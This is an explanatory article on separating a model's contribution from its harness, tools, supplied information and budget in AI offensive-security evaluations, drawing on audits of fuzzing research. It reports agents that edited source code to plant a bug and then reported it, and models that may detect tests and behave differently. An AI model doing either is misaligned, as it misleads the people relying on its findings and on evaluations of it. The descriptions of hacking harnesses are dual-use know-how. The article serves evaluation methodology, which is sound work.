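# Attributing cyber capability to the model or its harness in offensive security evaluations

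## The parts of an AI hacking test

Offensive security evaluations measure how well an AI system can find weaknesses in software or break into computer networks. Testers give the system a program or a simulated company network, let it work until it succeeds or reaches a limit, and record how far it got. The UK government has tested language models this way since 2023, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and model developers, universities and security companies now run such tests too. News of a result usually names a model, but the result also depends on the software connected to that model. A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or attack anything without other software.

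### One search, step by step

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) describes a search for bugs in open-source software in which all the parts of the test are easy to see. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote it at Anthropic, which sells the model.

A run starts with a container (a sealed software environment without internet access) that holds a program and its source code. Inside the container, the researchers start Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Mythos Preview, and give it a one-paragraph prompt to find a security vulnerability. The model reads some of the code and proposes where a bug might be. It then writes a command, such as one that runs the program on a chosen input. Claude Code executes the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The model revises its proposal, perhaps adds debugging code,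 and writes another command. This repeats until the model either reports that there is no bug or submits a bug report with an exploit (an input or program that turns a vulnerability into unauthorised behaviour) and the steps to reproduce it.

The *target* is the program under attack. The *model* is the trained network alone, here Mythos Preview. The *harness* is the software that runs the model as an agent, including its prompts, command loop, memory, sub-agents and checks. Here it is Claude Code, which is general-purpose; a *custom harness* is one built or tuned for the task under test. The *tools* are the programs the model can use through the harness, such as a debugger. The *information supplied* is whatever the testers disclose about the target, here the source code and the name of a file to focus on.

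Another part of the test is the *oracle*, the check that decides whether an attempt succeeded. When Carlini and colleagues searched FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for bugs, they used Address Sanitizer as the oracle. This tool makes a program crash as soon as it accesses memory it should not. The researchers had not yet seen a false positive from it.

The last part is the *inference budget*, which is the amount of tokens (word fragments), money or time that a system may use on a task while running. Carlini and colleagues made a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000. The run that found the most serious bug, which was 27 years old, cost less than $50. They point out that this smaller figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The budget for finding the bug therefore includes all thousand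 runs.

They describe the arrangement as simple, which it is by the standards of the field, but it contains more than Claude Code. Before the search, the model rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to hold an interesting bug, and the search begins with the highest-rated files. Each copy of the model gets a different file. At the end, a fresh copy reads each bug report and judges whether the bug is real and worth attention. People designed these steps, so they count as harness, although the model does the work within them. The borders between the parts of a test can blur. For example, the model produces the file ratings, the harness acts on them, and the next run receives the outcome as information.

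The notation in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) helps show why the harness should matter so much. Let *sₜ* be the full state of a run at step *t*, including everything the harness has stored. The harness turns this state into a text *c*(*sₜ*). The model draws its next action *aₜ* from a probability distribution π(· | *c*(*sₜ*)), the environment returns an observation *oₜ*, and the harness builds the next state from *sₜ*, *aₜ* and *oₜ*. The model receives only *c*(*sₜ*), so if the harness drops a line of output that held the decisive clue, the model can't use it. A clue can be lost within a few steps. In Cybench, an early benchmark of hacking puzzles, the agent's memory held only the initial prompt and the last three exchanges, according to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*.

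Zhang and colleagues treat error recovery and coherence over long tasks as properties of the harness, not the model. This seems slightly oversimplified for hacking tests, because a model that can run commands can also save notes to a file and read them back. A better model may therefore compensate for some of the harness's memory limits.

### The score as a function

For a fixed target and a fixed oracle, the score can be written as

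*S*(*m*, *h*, *t*, *i*, *b*)

where *m* is the model, *h* the harness, *t* the tools, *i* the information supplied and *b* the inference budget. Depending on the test, *S* may be the share of tasks solved or the number of steps completed. It is an average, since a model's output varies from one run to the next, and testers estimate it from however many attempts they can afford. Zhang and colleagues use a function of two arguments, *B*(*M*, *H*), for agents in general. Hacking tests need the other three spelled out because testers vary them so widely.

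A published score is the value of this function at one setting of all five arguments. The attribution problem is that readers take it as a fact about *m*. The usual way of publishing scores encourages this because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, it includes the model and leaves out the other arguments. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) makes the same criticism and asks that every benchmark report identify both model and harness.

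*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) tested how many of 898 known vulnerabilities seven models could turn into working exploits, with two hours for each vulnerability. (Some authors work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models were tested; the academic authors designed the benchmark.) Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. Mythos Preview ran in Claude Code with an extra file of instructions, while GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI. Because both the model (*m*) and the harness (*h*) changed, we can't tell from these two scores how much of the 37-exploit difference is due to each.

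A different pair from the same experiment is far more informative. Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, also ran in Claude Code and succeeded on 15. Apart from the extra instructions, the harness was nearly the same for both Anthropic models, so most of the difference between 15 and 157 must come from the model. This conclusion holds only for Claude Code with a two-hour limit, and the difference might be smaller or larger under another harness. The amount by which one part's effect depends on the other parts is called the *interaction* between them.

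The harness can also hide differences between models altogether. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares harnesses by how many of the critical decisions they take over. When the harness carries out every critical step and the model only fills in templates, models tie because they have nothing left to decide. Differences appear when the model does everything. The paper concludes that a score reported without this level of harness control "is not interpretable". I think that is too strong for any test with a sound oracle, since the score still shows that some combination containing the model got that far. However, two scores reported without the level can't be compared.

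The AI Security Institute states the test settings when it reports one of its results. By its estimate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% chance of completing a hacking task that would take a human expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies to the institute's own set-up, a budget of 2.5 million tokens for each task, and tasks like those in its narrow suite.

### The kinds of test

*Capture-the-flag* puzzles hide a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. The flag serves as the oracle, which determines whether an attempt succeeded. Cybench uses 40 of these puzzles from four competitions, where the fastest human teams solved them in between two minutes and 25 hours. No model could solve the AI Security Institute's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, with up to 50 million tokens per run.

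*Exploit-writing benchmarks* start from a known vulnerability. ExploitGym supplies the source code, the compiled program, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it, but withholds the patch by default. An attempt succeeds if it retrieves a flag that only unauthorised code execution can reach and a second AI agent judges that the exploit used the intended bug. The benchmark therefore measures exploit writing, and a high score is weak evidence of the ability to find bugs.

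*Cyber ranges* are simulated networks in which the system must chain many steps together, starting from initial access to the network. The AI Security Institute estimates that a human would take about 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", a range with 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. As late as July 2026, the institute noted that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route to the goal. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's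 *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A setup error gave it a head start, which made the range somewhat easier than its designers intended.

*Searches for zero-days*, vulnerabilities unknown to those responsible for the software, use real products. A model cannot have memorised the answers, because nobody had them, but a failed search is hard to interpret because there may have been nothing to find. FrontierCyber, a test by the security firm Irregular, sets concrete objectives on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, though most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved.

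These tests differ greatly in how much they require of the harness. A short puzzle needs little memory. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the original set-up for "The Last Ones", in which the harness alternated between reasoning and commands, gave access to the security tools of Kali Linux, and compressed the record of earlier steps so that a run could reach 100 million tokens. A poor summary halfway through such a run could make it fail. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models often do well on single tasks but then fail to put them in sequence. Such a failure could come from the model or from what the harness kept of the earlier steps.

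### Fuzzing, an older case of the same problem

Security researchers faced a version of this problem before language models could hack. Fuzzing finds bugs automatically by running a program on generated inputs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) summarizes it as a short loop. The fuzzer starts with *seeds*, which are example inputs such as small image files. It chooses one, mutates it (by flipping some bits, for example) and runs the program on the result. If the program does something interesting, the fuzzer adds the mutated input to its queue for further mutation. It repeats these steps until it reaches a goal or runs out of time.

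Which inputs count as interesting depends on what the fuzzer can observe. A "black box" fuzzer detects only whether the program crashed. A "gray box" fuzzer also records which branches of the code the input reached, so it can build on an input that reached new branches even if the program didn't crash. A "white box" fuzzer analyses the code itself, which takes more computation per input.

Each step of the loop can be replaced, and researchers usually set out to improve one of them. Some of the 32 papers that Klees and colleagues reviewed propose better seeds, and others propose a better rule for choosing or mutating inputs. But the bug count comes from running the complete fuzzer on particular programs, with particular seeds, for a chosen number of hours. Seeds play much the same role as *i* in an AI test, and the time limit is a budget. Chance also affects the count, because two runs with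 identical settings can find different bugs. To credit a new rule for choosing inputs, a researcher has to compare the new fuzzer with another one, the *baseline*, and keep everything else the same over repeated runs. Klees and colleagues found problems in the evaluations of all 32 papers.

In fuzzing papers, "harness" often means the small program that feeds generated inputs to the code under test. Calling that program a *fuzz target* is clearer and leaves "harness" for the software around a model. Both can easily come up in one discussion, since ExploitGym drew 520 of its tasks from projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service. Usage also varies within AI. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent harness from the "evaluation harness", which hands out the tasks and grades the results, and adds that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating harness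 and model together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the loop and counts prompts and tool descriptions as "scaffolding".

### Who needs the answer

Developers need it because some of them have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. A developer controls the model, *m*, but after release other people choose the harness, tools and budget. The developer therefore has to estimate what the model could do for users who are more skilled or more patient than the developer's own testers.

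Defenders want to know which attackers to expect. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). If success depends mostly on the model, the greatest danger comes from whoever has access to the few best models. If a good harness can make up the difference, a cheap model that anyone can download may be enough. The consulting firm Booz Allen, which sells a defensive product, ranks models that issue commands without a tool menu or added harness, and had 30 of them on its list by October (Booz Allen, 2026). When the firm gave an attack harness to the model that placed 15th of 18 in its first ranking, that model matched the leader, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

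Buyers of security software must also weigh price when choosing between a harness and a stronger model. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company Aisle, says the harness he is selling mixes proprietary models with tuned open ones and hunts for bugs at a fraction of the cost of brute-force searches with frontier models. A buyer would want to see the harness and the stronger model tested on the same code, with the same budget and oracle.

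## How fuzzing researchers audited their own experiments

Klees and colleagues started from ten influential fuzzing papers and followed citations in both directions until they had 32, published between 2012 and 2018. For each paper, they noted the baseline, the target programs, the seeds, the number and length of the runs, and the method of counting bugs. They found gaps in all 32 evaluations. These gaps didn't prove any result wrong, so the researchers used more than 50,000 CPU hours to test how such gaps can affect a comparison.

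"Evaluating Fuzz Testing" compared AFL, the baseline in 14 of the 32 papers it reviewed, with AFLFast, a version of AFL with a different rule for choosing which inputs to mutate. On the program nm, one run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found around 800. Over 30 runs, however, AFLFast found more, with a median of nearly 1,250 compared with 400 for AFL. Nearly three fifths of the 32 papers seemed to have compared single runs. The results also depended on the program tested. AFLFast generally did better on nm and two related tools for handling compiled code, but it had no statistically significant advantage on two image-processing programs. Changing the starting inputs or the length of the runs could also erase or reverse a difference.

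The experiment shows that a careful, honest researcher could have reported either fuzzer as better, depending on the set-up. It covered only one pair of fuzzers and five programs, so we can't infer from it how many of the 32 published results were wrong.

Six years later, in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) checked whether practice had changed. They collected 289 fuzzing papers published at seven leading security and software engineering conferences between 2018 and 2023, and reviewed a random sample of 150 in detail. They also tried to reproduce parts of eight papers, using the original settings where these were sensible and otherwise ten 24-hour runs on one processor core. They could not fully support the eight papers' claims. They had picked these papers because something in the evaluation caught their attention, so this result is not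 a failure rate for the field, and the random sample of 150 is better evidence of that rate.

### The standards, step by step

Klees and colleagues' recommendations follow the order in which a researcher sets up a comparison:

1. Compare the new fuzzer with a relevant baseline, since otherwise nobody can tell what the new idea added.
2. Test on a representative sample of programs, including some with known bugs, so that there is a ground truth to count against.
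3. Run each configuration many times, for 24 hours, and document the seeds. Ideally, try several sets of seeds, including an empty one.
4. Count the bugs found, because finding bugs is the purpose of a fuzzer. Code coverage (how much of the program's code the inputs reached) is a secondary measure.
5. Use a statistical test to check that the difference is unlikely to be chance.

*FuzzBench* (Simon, Sprabery and Arya, 2021) presented a Google service that runs competing fuzzers on the same programs under the same conditions. Its developers learned that results vary a great deal with the seed inputs. A run without seeds shows which fuzzers can get past a difficult check in the code on their own. The developers advise against starting from a saturated corpus, a collection of inputs that already reaches nearly everything the fuzzers could reach. Hardly any fuzzer can add to such a collection,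 so good and bad ones look alike.

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, 20 times each, for 23 hours. Fuzzers that covered more code also found more bugs, but the fuzzer with the best coverage did not always find the most bugs. They recommend testing on at least ten real programs, with at least ten runs on each and 12 hours per run, and preferably double all three. They say researchers should report both coverage and bugs, and compare a new fuzzer with the one it extends. Researchers should also consider developing the fuzzer on one set of programs and testing it on another, to avoid tuning it to the test programs.

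Schloegel and colleagues kept most of this in their revised practices, which call for at least ten runs of at least 24 hours each. They ask authors to give every fuzzer fair access to the same seeds, publish those seeds, and state the exact version of every fuzzer, program and fuzz target. They also ask authors who modify an existing fuzzer to keep its change history intact so that others can see the changes.

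The most important addition for attribution is ablation, in which researchers switch a fuzzer's design choices on or off one at a time. They should do this whenever a new fuzzer contains several separable choices. Suppose a fuzzer has a new rule for choosing inputs and also runs each input faster. It might beat its baseline through speed alone, and researchers who compared only the two complete fuzzers would credit the rule. Schloegel and colleagues ran this kind of test on the prize-winning fuzzer DARWIN and found no significant difference when they replaced its central algorithm with random choice.

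### What authors left out

In the 150 papers, 20% of evaluations omitted at least one relevant state-of-the-art fuzzer. Another 3% omitted their own baseline, the existing fuzzer that the new one was built on. Omitting the baseline is worse for attribution because the older code may be the reason the new fuzzer beats its rivals.

A quarter of the papers did not state how many CPU cores they used, and half did not disclose the actual seeds. Only 20% had a section on threats to validity, where authors discuss what could make their results wrong. Results were also hard to compare across papers because 576 of the 753 target programs appeared in only one paper. However, 74% of the full set of 289 papers published their code.

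Several conferences now ask independent reviewers to examine a paper's artifact (its code and data) and award badges. An "available" badge means others can obtain the artifact, and a "functional" badge means it works. Reviewers can award both without reproducing the paper's results. Two conferences also offer to reproduce results, but reviewers did so for only 16 of 57 eligible papers.

FuzzJIT, a fuzzer for the compilers inside web browsers' JavaScript engines, had both the available and the functional badge. Its 2023 paper reported that it covered 33% more code than the established fuzzer Fuzzilli in Safari's engine, 21% more in Chrome's and 16% more in Firefox's. When Schloegel and colleagues ran both fuzzers, FuzzJIT covered 2%, 3% and 12% less, respectively. The paper also reported that 90% to 97% of FuzzJIT's generated test programs ran without an uncaught error, against about 64% for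 Fuzzilli. In the new runs, FuzzJIT's rate was 64% to 66%, slightly below Fuzzilli's.

Schloegel and colleagues suspect that the FuzzJIT team used an outdated version of Fuzzilli as the baseline. The team apparently took it from a benchmark collection, while FuzzJIT itself builds on a newer version. If so, the reported gain included improvements that Fuzzilli's own developers had made between the two versions. This remains a guess because the FuzzJIT team did not reply.

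A badge is still useful, because an artifact that runs lets other people find the problem. The artifact for MemLock, another fuzzer with badges, limited the memory available to one target program, which the paper didn't mention. When Schloegel and colleagues removed the limit, the claimed crashes no longer appeared.

### Updates since 2024

Later work has questioned parts of the standards themselves. Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In Bugs We Trust?*, tested the advice to rank fuzzers by bugs. They split a benchmark's programs at random into two halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and measured how well the two rankings agreed. For *n* fuzzers, if *d* is the difference between a fuzzer's two ranks, the agreement is

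1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. They averaged this over many random splits. Rankings by coverage agreed strongly. Rankings by bugs agreed only weakly on FuzzBench and moderately on Magma, a benchmark designed for counting bugs. On FuzzBench, coverage on one half even predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bugs did. Bugs are rare, so a few lucky finds can reorder the table. The same is probably true of models ranked by a handful of zero-days, and anyone with task-by-task scores could check it with this method.

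Holl, Weiß and Borgolte found issues at every stage of FuzzBench's coverage analysis that could affect the reported numbers. Researchers who follow the advice to use a standard benchmark may therefore all have the same measurement error in their results.

Schiller (2026) followed up on published improvements and found that fuzzer performance had not improved consistently and had sometimes got worse. Maintainers had merged only a small fraction of the academic extensions to AFL or its widely used successor, AFL++. They may have rejected some for reasons unrelated to performance, such as the work of maintaining the code. Still, if most of the reported gains had been real and general, more of them would probably have reached the tools people use.

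The standards have also spread to neighbouring fields. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) applies them to tools for the programming language Rust, and adds that authors should publish the automatically generated list of every library version in a build. *SoK: You Find What You Seek* (2026), on fuzzing hardware designs, recommends that every evaluation identify the design's version and configuration, the objective, the oracle, the starting inputs, the tools, and the time and resource budget. These items roughly match the arguments of *S*(*m*, *h*, *t*, *i*, *b*), plus the target and the oracle.

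### The same standards for AI hacking tests

Most of the fuzzing standards have a direct counterpart:

| Fuzzing | AI hacking test |
|---|---|
| Compare with the fuzzer that the new one extends | To credit a harness, run the same model in a general-purpose harness. To credit a model, run an older model in the same harness. |
| Use representative programs, some with known bugs | Use several kinds of task, each with a reliable oracle |
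| Give every fuzzer the same documented seeds | Give every system the same source code, descriptions and hints |
| Avoid a saturated corpus | Avoid tasks that every model solves and hints that leave little to find |
| Allocate equal cores and hours | Allocate equal inference budgets |
| Repeat runs and test the difference statistically | Repeat attempts at each task and do the same |
| State exact versions | State the model version, harness version, prompts and settings |
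| Develop on some programs, test on others | Tune the harness on some tasks and report results on others |
| Switch design choices off one at a time | Remove memory, sub-agents or checks from the harness one at a time |
| Discuss threats to validity | Discuss them, including refusals and answers the model may have memorised |

Audits of security research that uses language models have found gaps much like those in fuzzing. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers on AI attack prototypes. The median was five runs per model, and only half of the papers stated a time limit for runs. Seven papers used an earlier AI prototype as a baseline. In five of those, it was PentestGPT, which depends on a human operator, so the operator's choices become part of the baseline. A conventional tool can be a poor baseline too. The web scanner ZAP's automatic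 mode stops after one minute by default, so beating it in that mode is weak evidence of a system's capability.

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) audited 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 on language models and security for nine pitfalls, and found at least one in every paper. The most common was failing to identify the exact model, which affected 73.6% of papers throughout, and none of these papers discussed it. Fuzzing papers had the fewest pitfalls on average, but the audit included only eight.

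The problem with badges has reappeared. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, examined 104 papers on AI systems that reproduce or confirm known vulnerabilities. Of these, 59 had artifacts that other people could obtain. Chen tried 18 of the artifacts; ten ran unmodified and one more ran after a small repair. Chen then took 30 cases that had signalled success in one paper's benchmark and reran them on patched software, where the bug should be gone. The success signal still appeared in 20 cases. In one of them, the test program crashed the software by a route unrelated to the vulnerability it was supposed to trigger, so the fix made no difference. Chen calls the results exploratory, and the 30 cases come from a single benchmark, but they show that an artifact can run and report success without reproducing the vulnerability.

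Ablation is not yet routine in work that combines fuzzing with language models. *LLM-Assisted Model-Based Fuzzing of Protocol Implementations* (2025) compares a complete system with other fuzzers and explicitly omits ablation because its aim was to demonstrate automation with little manual effort, so readers can't tell how much the language model added. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes a leaderboard that isolates the model by keeping the harness the same and using a single model in each run to both find and patch bugs. The leaderboard covers 36 challenges from AIxCC, a US government competition, and its ranking strictly applies only to models in that harness.

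### Where the analogy is weak

Anyone can still download and rerun the 2017 version of AFL that Klees and colleagues used, but a developer may withdraw a closed model or change it without changing its name. When Evertz and colleagues gave the same hate-speech task to two versions of GPT-4, one caught 82% of the hateful posts and the other caught 41%.

Stating exact versions therefore matters even more for models, but it no longer guarantees that anyone can repeat the experiment. Testers should rerun the baseline alongside the new system instead of copying its score from an old paper. They should also publish complete logs, which readers can still check after the model becomes unavailable. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) comes with the logs of all 400 attack runs, the code that produced them and the exact name of each model. Only one of the four names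 contains a date, so there is still some doubt about which versions were tested. Readers can also use this record to catch errors in other papers. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a 400-run study, apparently this one, as covering five models rather than four.

Closed models also limit ablation. A tester can remove a single component of the harness but can only replace the model as a whole. The tester can therefore measure the model's contribution only relative to another model, and the result depends on which model they choose for the comparison.

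The rule of equal conditions has another difficulty. Developers often train models to work inside their own harness, so using the same harness for every model may still favor one of them. Evertz and colleagues count using a fixed prompt for all models as a pitfall, and found prompt problems of this kind in 32% of papers. Equal information, tools and budgets remain sound requirements, but it seems better to test each model twice, once in a common harness and once in the one its developer recommends. If the models rank differently in the two tests, their ranking in the common harness partly reflects the harness.

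A fuzzer also has no memory of bug reports, whereas a model may have seen the solution to a puzzle during training. The 2026 survey of penetration testing cites a comparison with live competitions in which removing 71 memorised cases lowered the mean success rate by 29 percentage points. But when Evertz and colleagues asked seven models to complete 100 functions and 100 descriptions of code changes from PrimeVul, a well-known collection of real vulnerabilities, no model reproduced any of them. This is good evidence against word-for-word memory, though a model could have learned something from the material even if it cannot recite it.

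Schloegel and colleagues want fuzzing researchers to reuse established targets and publish everything, but models can memorise published tests, which gradually makes the results less reliable. Böhme and colleagues' separation of development and test programs still works if the test programs are newer than the model's training data. Happe and Cito point out that such a cutoff excludes older techniques, which still matter because company networks contain old software. They suggest randomising names, passwords and file paths each time a test runs, and adding canaries, unique strings that later reveal whether a model's training data included the test.

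Unlike a fuzzer, a model may refuse a task, and the oracle then records a failure even though the model never attempted it. More runs only give a more precise estimate of how often the model both attempts the task and succeeds, without separating the two. Refusals can also distort an ablation's results. If a new prompt makes the model refuse less often, the harness appears to have added skill. Testers should count refusals separately and state whether the developer's safeguards were on, as the AI Security Institute did for Zero Energy.

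Finally, a model may detect that it is in a test and behave differently than it would against a real target. Repeated runs, statistical tests and equal budgets can't reveal this, because the same bias may affect every run. Of the fuzzing standards, using realistic targets helps most. Published transcripts also help, since readers can search them for remarks about being tested, although a model can detect a test without writing that down. Canaries make the problem worse if the model can read the string during the test, because the string is a strong clue that the target is a benchmark.

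## What changes when the same model gets a different harness

When a tester replaces harness *h*₁ with *h*₂ and keeps everything else the same, the gain is

*S*(*m*, *h*₂, *t*, *i*, *b*) − *S*(*m*, *h*₁, *t*, *i*, *b*)

Few published comparisons isolate the harness's effect this well, because a new harness usually brings new tools and higher spending. A harness also combines several mechanisms, each compensating for a different weakness in the model.

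### What each part of a harness does

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also sells security services, has described its bug-finding harness in unusual detail in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026). Its engineers began with about 450 lines of instructions for a single agent session and, in about six weeks, turned them into a system that could scan 128 code repositories. They advise adding a part only when its absence slows the work down, so their account links most parts to a specific failure.

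The *command loop* lets a model test a suspected bug instead of only describing it. Cloudflare saw its biggest jump in quality when its bug-hunting agents got an isolated environment for running code. Because the loop lets a model correct a wrong guess, the final score may not show how often its first reading of the code was wrong. The loop can also add errors. Sometimes a failed request to the model provider came back as ordinary text, and the harness treated the task as finished. In a published test, that error would count against the model.

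*Context and memory handling* deals with the limited amount of text a model can read at once, its context window. Cloudflare's single session filled this window after about an hour, and compressing the earlier text lost bugs the model had already found. The engineers now save every result in a database, give each agent a narrow job and keep it below a quarter of its window. This setup can hide a model's inability to keep track of a long investigation, because no single agent has to conduct one.

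*Planning* keeps the model from searching aimlessly, as it did when Cloudflare's engineers asked it to find vulnerabilities in a whole repository. Now some agents map the code and write a list of tasks, each pairing one type of attack with one area of the code. A good score in this harness is therefore weak evidence that a hunting agent could have chosen where to look without the list.

*Parallel sub-agents* let a harness search more of the code. Cloudflare estimates that one session can usefully cover perhaps a tenth of a percent of a 100,000-line repository before compression begins, so its harness typically runs about fifty hunters at once. A hunter that notices something outside its task can start another agent to pursue it. The share of tasks that begin this way ranges from almost none to about a fifth, depending on the model, so the same harness runs differently with different models.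 Anthropic's researchers nevertheless found serious bugs with an ordinary coding agent by starting many copies on different files. This is compatible with Cloudflare's account because finding some serious bugs requires much less coverage than searching a company's entire code.

*Retries* compensate for a model's unreliability. One run of Cloudflare's original instructions found only about half the bugs that several runs found together. The later harness repeats any hunt that ends without a finding and searches thinly covered areas again. If the harness can recognise a success, a model that succeeds in one attempt in five may look as dependable as one that nearly always succeeds.

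*Independent checking* removes false findings. Cloudflare's engineers saw agents edit the source code to make an exploit work and then report the bug they had created. A separate agent now tries to disprove each finding and can't submit findings of its own. Of 20,799 candidates, about 12,057 passed this stage; the rest included false, duplicate and unconfirmed findings. A different model then checks the remaining findings again. Readers who see only the final list can't tell how many false claims the first model made or credit the list to one model. Checking matters most in searches for unknown bugs, which have no flag to show whether an attempt succeeded.

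A harness can also hold a model back. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a reference harness for penetration tests, notes that a harness can log and block an agent's actions, and that the agent can do only what the harness allows. A low score may therefore reflect the harness's limits.

### Booz Allen's ranking and its harness result

The best-known claim about harnesses comes from Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which introduced the Cyber Weapon Index in September. Each of 18 models controlled an attacking computer, one command at a time and without an added harness. A model's index is the mean of two scores:

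CWI = (VRS + KCAS) / 2

VRS, the Vulnerability Research Score, measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled programs without the source code. The test used a small program with a planted flaw and a large production library with a real, previously unreported flaw. KCAS, the Kill Chain Attainment Score, measures how far a model gets through seven stages of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to administrative control. The target was a defended network using Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Each model attempted the intrusion with and without an employee's login details. Booz Allen based these scores on network traffic and security logs, not on what the models claimed to have done.

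| Model | VRS | KCAS | Index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | 1 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | 36 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 | 15 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 9 | 4 | 18 |

Mythos took administrative control in every attempt when it had login details, and it was the only model to succeed without them. The vulnerability half of the index is harder to interpret. Booz Allen says that all nine frontier models it accessed through their providers' services scored zero on the real flaw, but also that Anthropic's frontier models identified the flaw and Mythos could exploit it. The Next Web noted that Booz Allen doesn't reconcile these statements.

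Booz Allen reports that "Claude Sonnet" rivalled Mythos when paired with an attack harness. It doesn't give a score for this combination, describe the harness or state the number of runs. For the main ranking, it says only that it repeated each test. It also omits Sonnet's version number, so the model may not be the Sonnet 5 in the table. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), the page with the October update, adds no scores for models paired with a harness.

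Booz Allen's discussion of the harness is about carrying an intrusion through to the end, which is only half of the index. It therefore doesn't support The Next Web's claim that the harness closed the 67-point gap between Sonnet 5 (13) and Mythos (80). If the harness raised Sonnet 5's intrusion score from 27 to 86, the same as Mythos's, but left its vulnerability score at zero, Sonnet 5's index would be (0 + 86) / 2 = 43, still 37 points behind. To close the whole gap, the harness would also have to raise the vulnerability score from 0 to 74.

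Even the smaller gain would matter to defenders, because Booz Allen describes the added software as relatively simple. But the firm did not report results for the other models with the harness, and it says it doesn't know how far open-weight or Chinese models would get with an optimised one. The ranking might stay the same if every model gained about as much as Sonnet, but it could change if weaker models gained most. Mythos had little room to improve on the test with login details, so a harness would have narrowed the gap there even if it were just as useful to Mythos on harder targets.

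Part of Sonnet's gain could also have come from fewer refusals. Booz Allen warns that a model may refuse an attack in one setting but carry it out when given cyber-specific tools or a different framing. Booz Allen gives no refusal counts for Sonnet, with or without the harness.

The firm says its bare set-up isolates the model's "native capability", but a bare command loop is itself a harness, so the ranking applies only to models run in that loop. The loop may penalise models trained to use structured tools more than models trained to work in a terminal.

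By the October update, Claude Opus 5, also running without an added harness, had taken full control in every attempt, with and without login details. An older model apparently needed a harness to do the same.

### One harness, several models

Cloudflare made the reverse comparison by running Mythos Preview and other frontier models through the same harness. The other models found a fair number of the same bugs, and in some cases their reasoning went further than the engineers expected. But they tended to describe an interesting bug without showing whether an attacker could use it. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious exploit and prove that it worked.

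If the harness was the same, the difference must come from the models, but Cloudflare gives no counts of bugs or completed exploits. Cloudflare also used Mythos Preview to improve the harness and adapt it to that model's strengths, so the harness may have suited the other models less. Mythos Preview also lacked the extra safeguards of generally available models, and those safeguards could have stopped some of the other models before they finished an exploit.

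Booz Allen's and Cloudflare's findings need not conflict. Many intrusions are long sequences of known techniques, and a harness can help a model keep track of its progress, recover from errors and continue. Combining minor bugs in unfamiliar code, however, requires the model to work out how they fit together, which retries and better memory can't do for it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by running the same models in both settings.

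Such comparisons are probably common inside companies. Eric Doerr, chief product officer of the security company Tenable, says in CyberScoop's *Forget the model* that one of the first things his company does with a new model is run it through Tenable's own harness and a set of benchmarks. Published results of this kind would be more useful than another account of one model succeeding with one harness.

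### Two accounts that credit the harness

Cato Networks, which sells network security, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a simulated company network. *The Agentic Attacker* (Mittelman, Soprin et al., 2026) describes connecting the model to an agent platform and hacking tools and giving it written guidance. According to CyberScoop, the agent began with an attacking computer, the target's public address and a low-level employee login. It had to discover the network's layout and software itself. Across six scenarios, the fastest successful attack took 40 minutes from a single prompt to full control.

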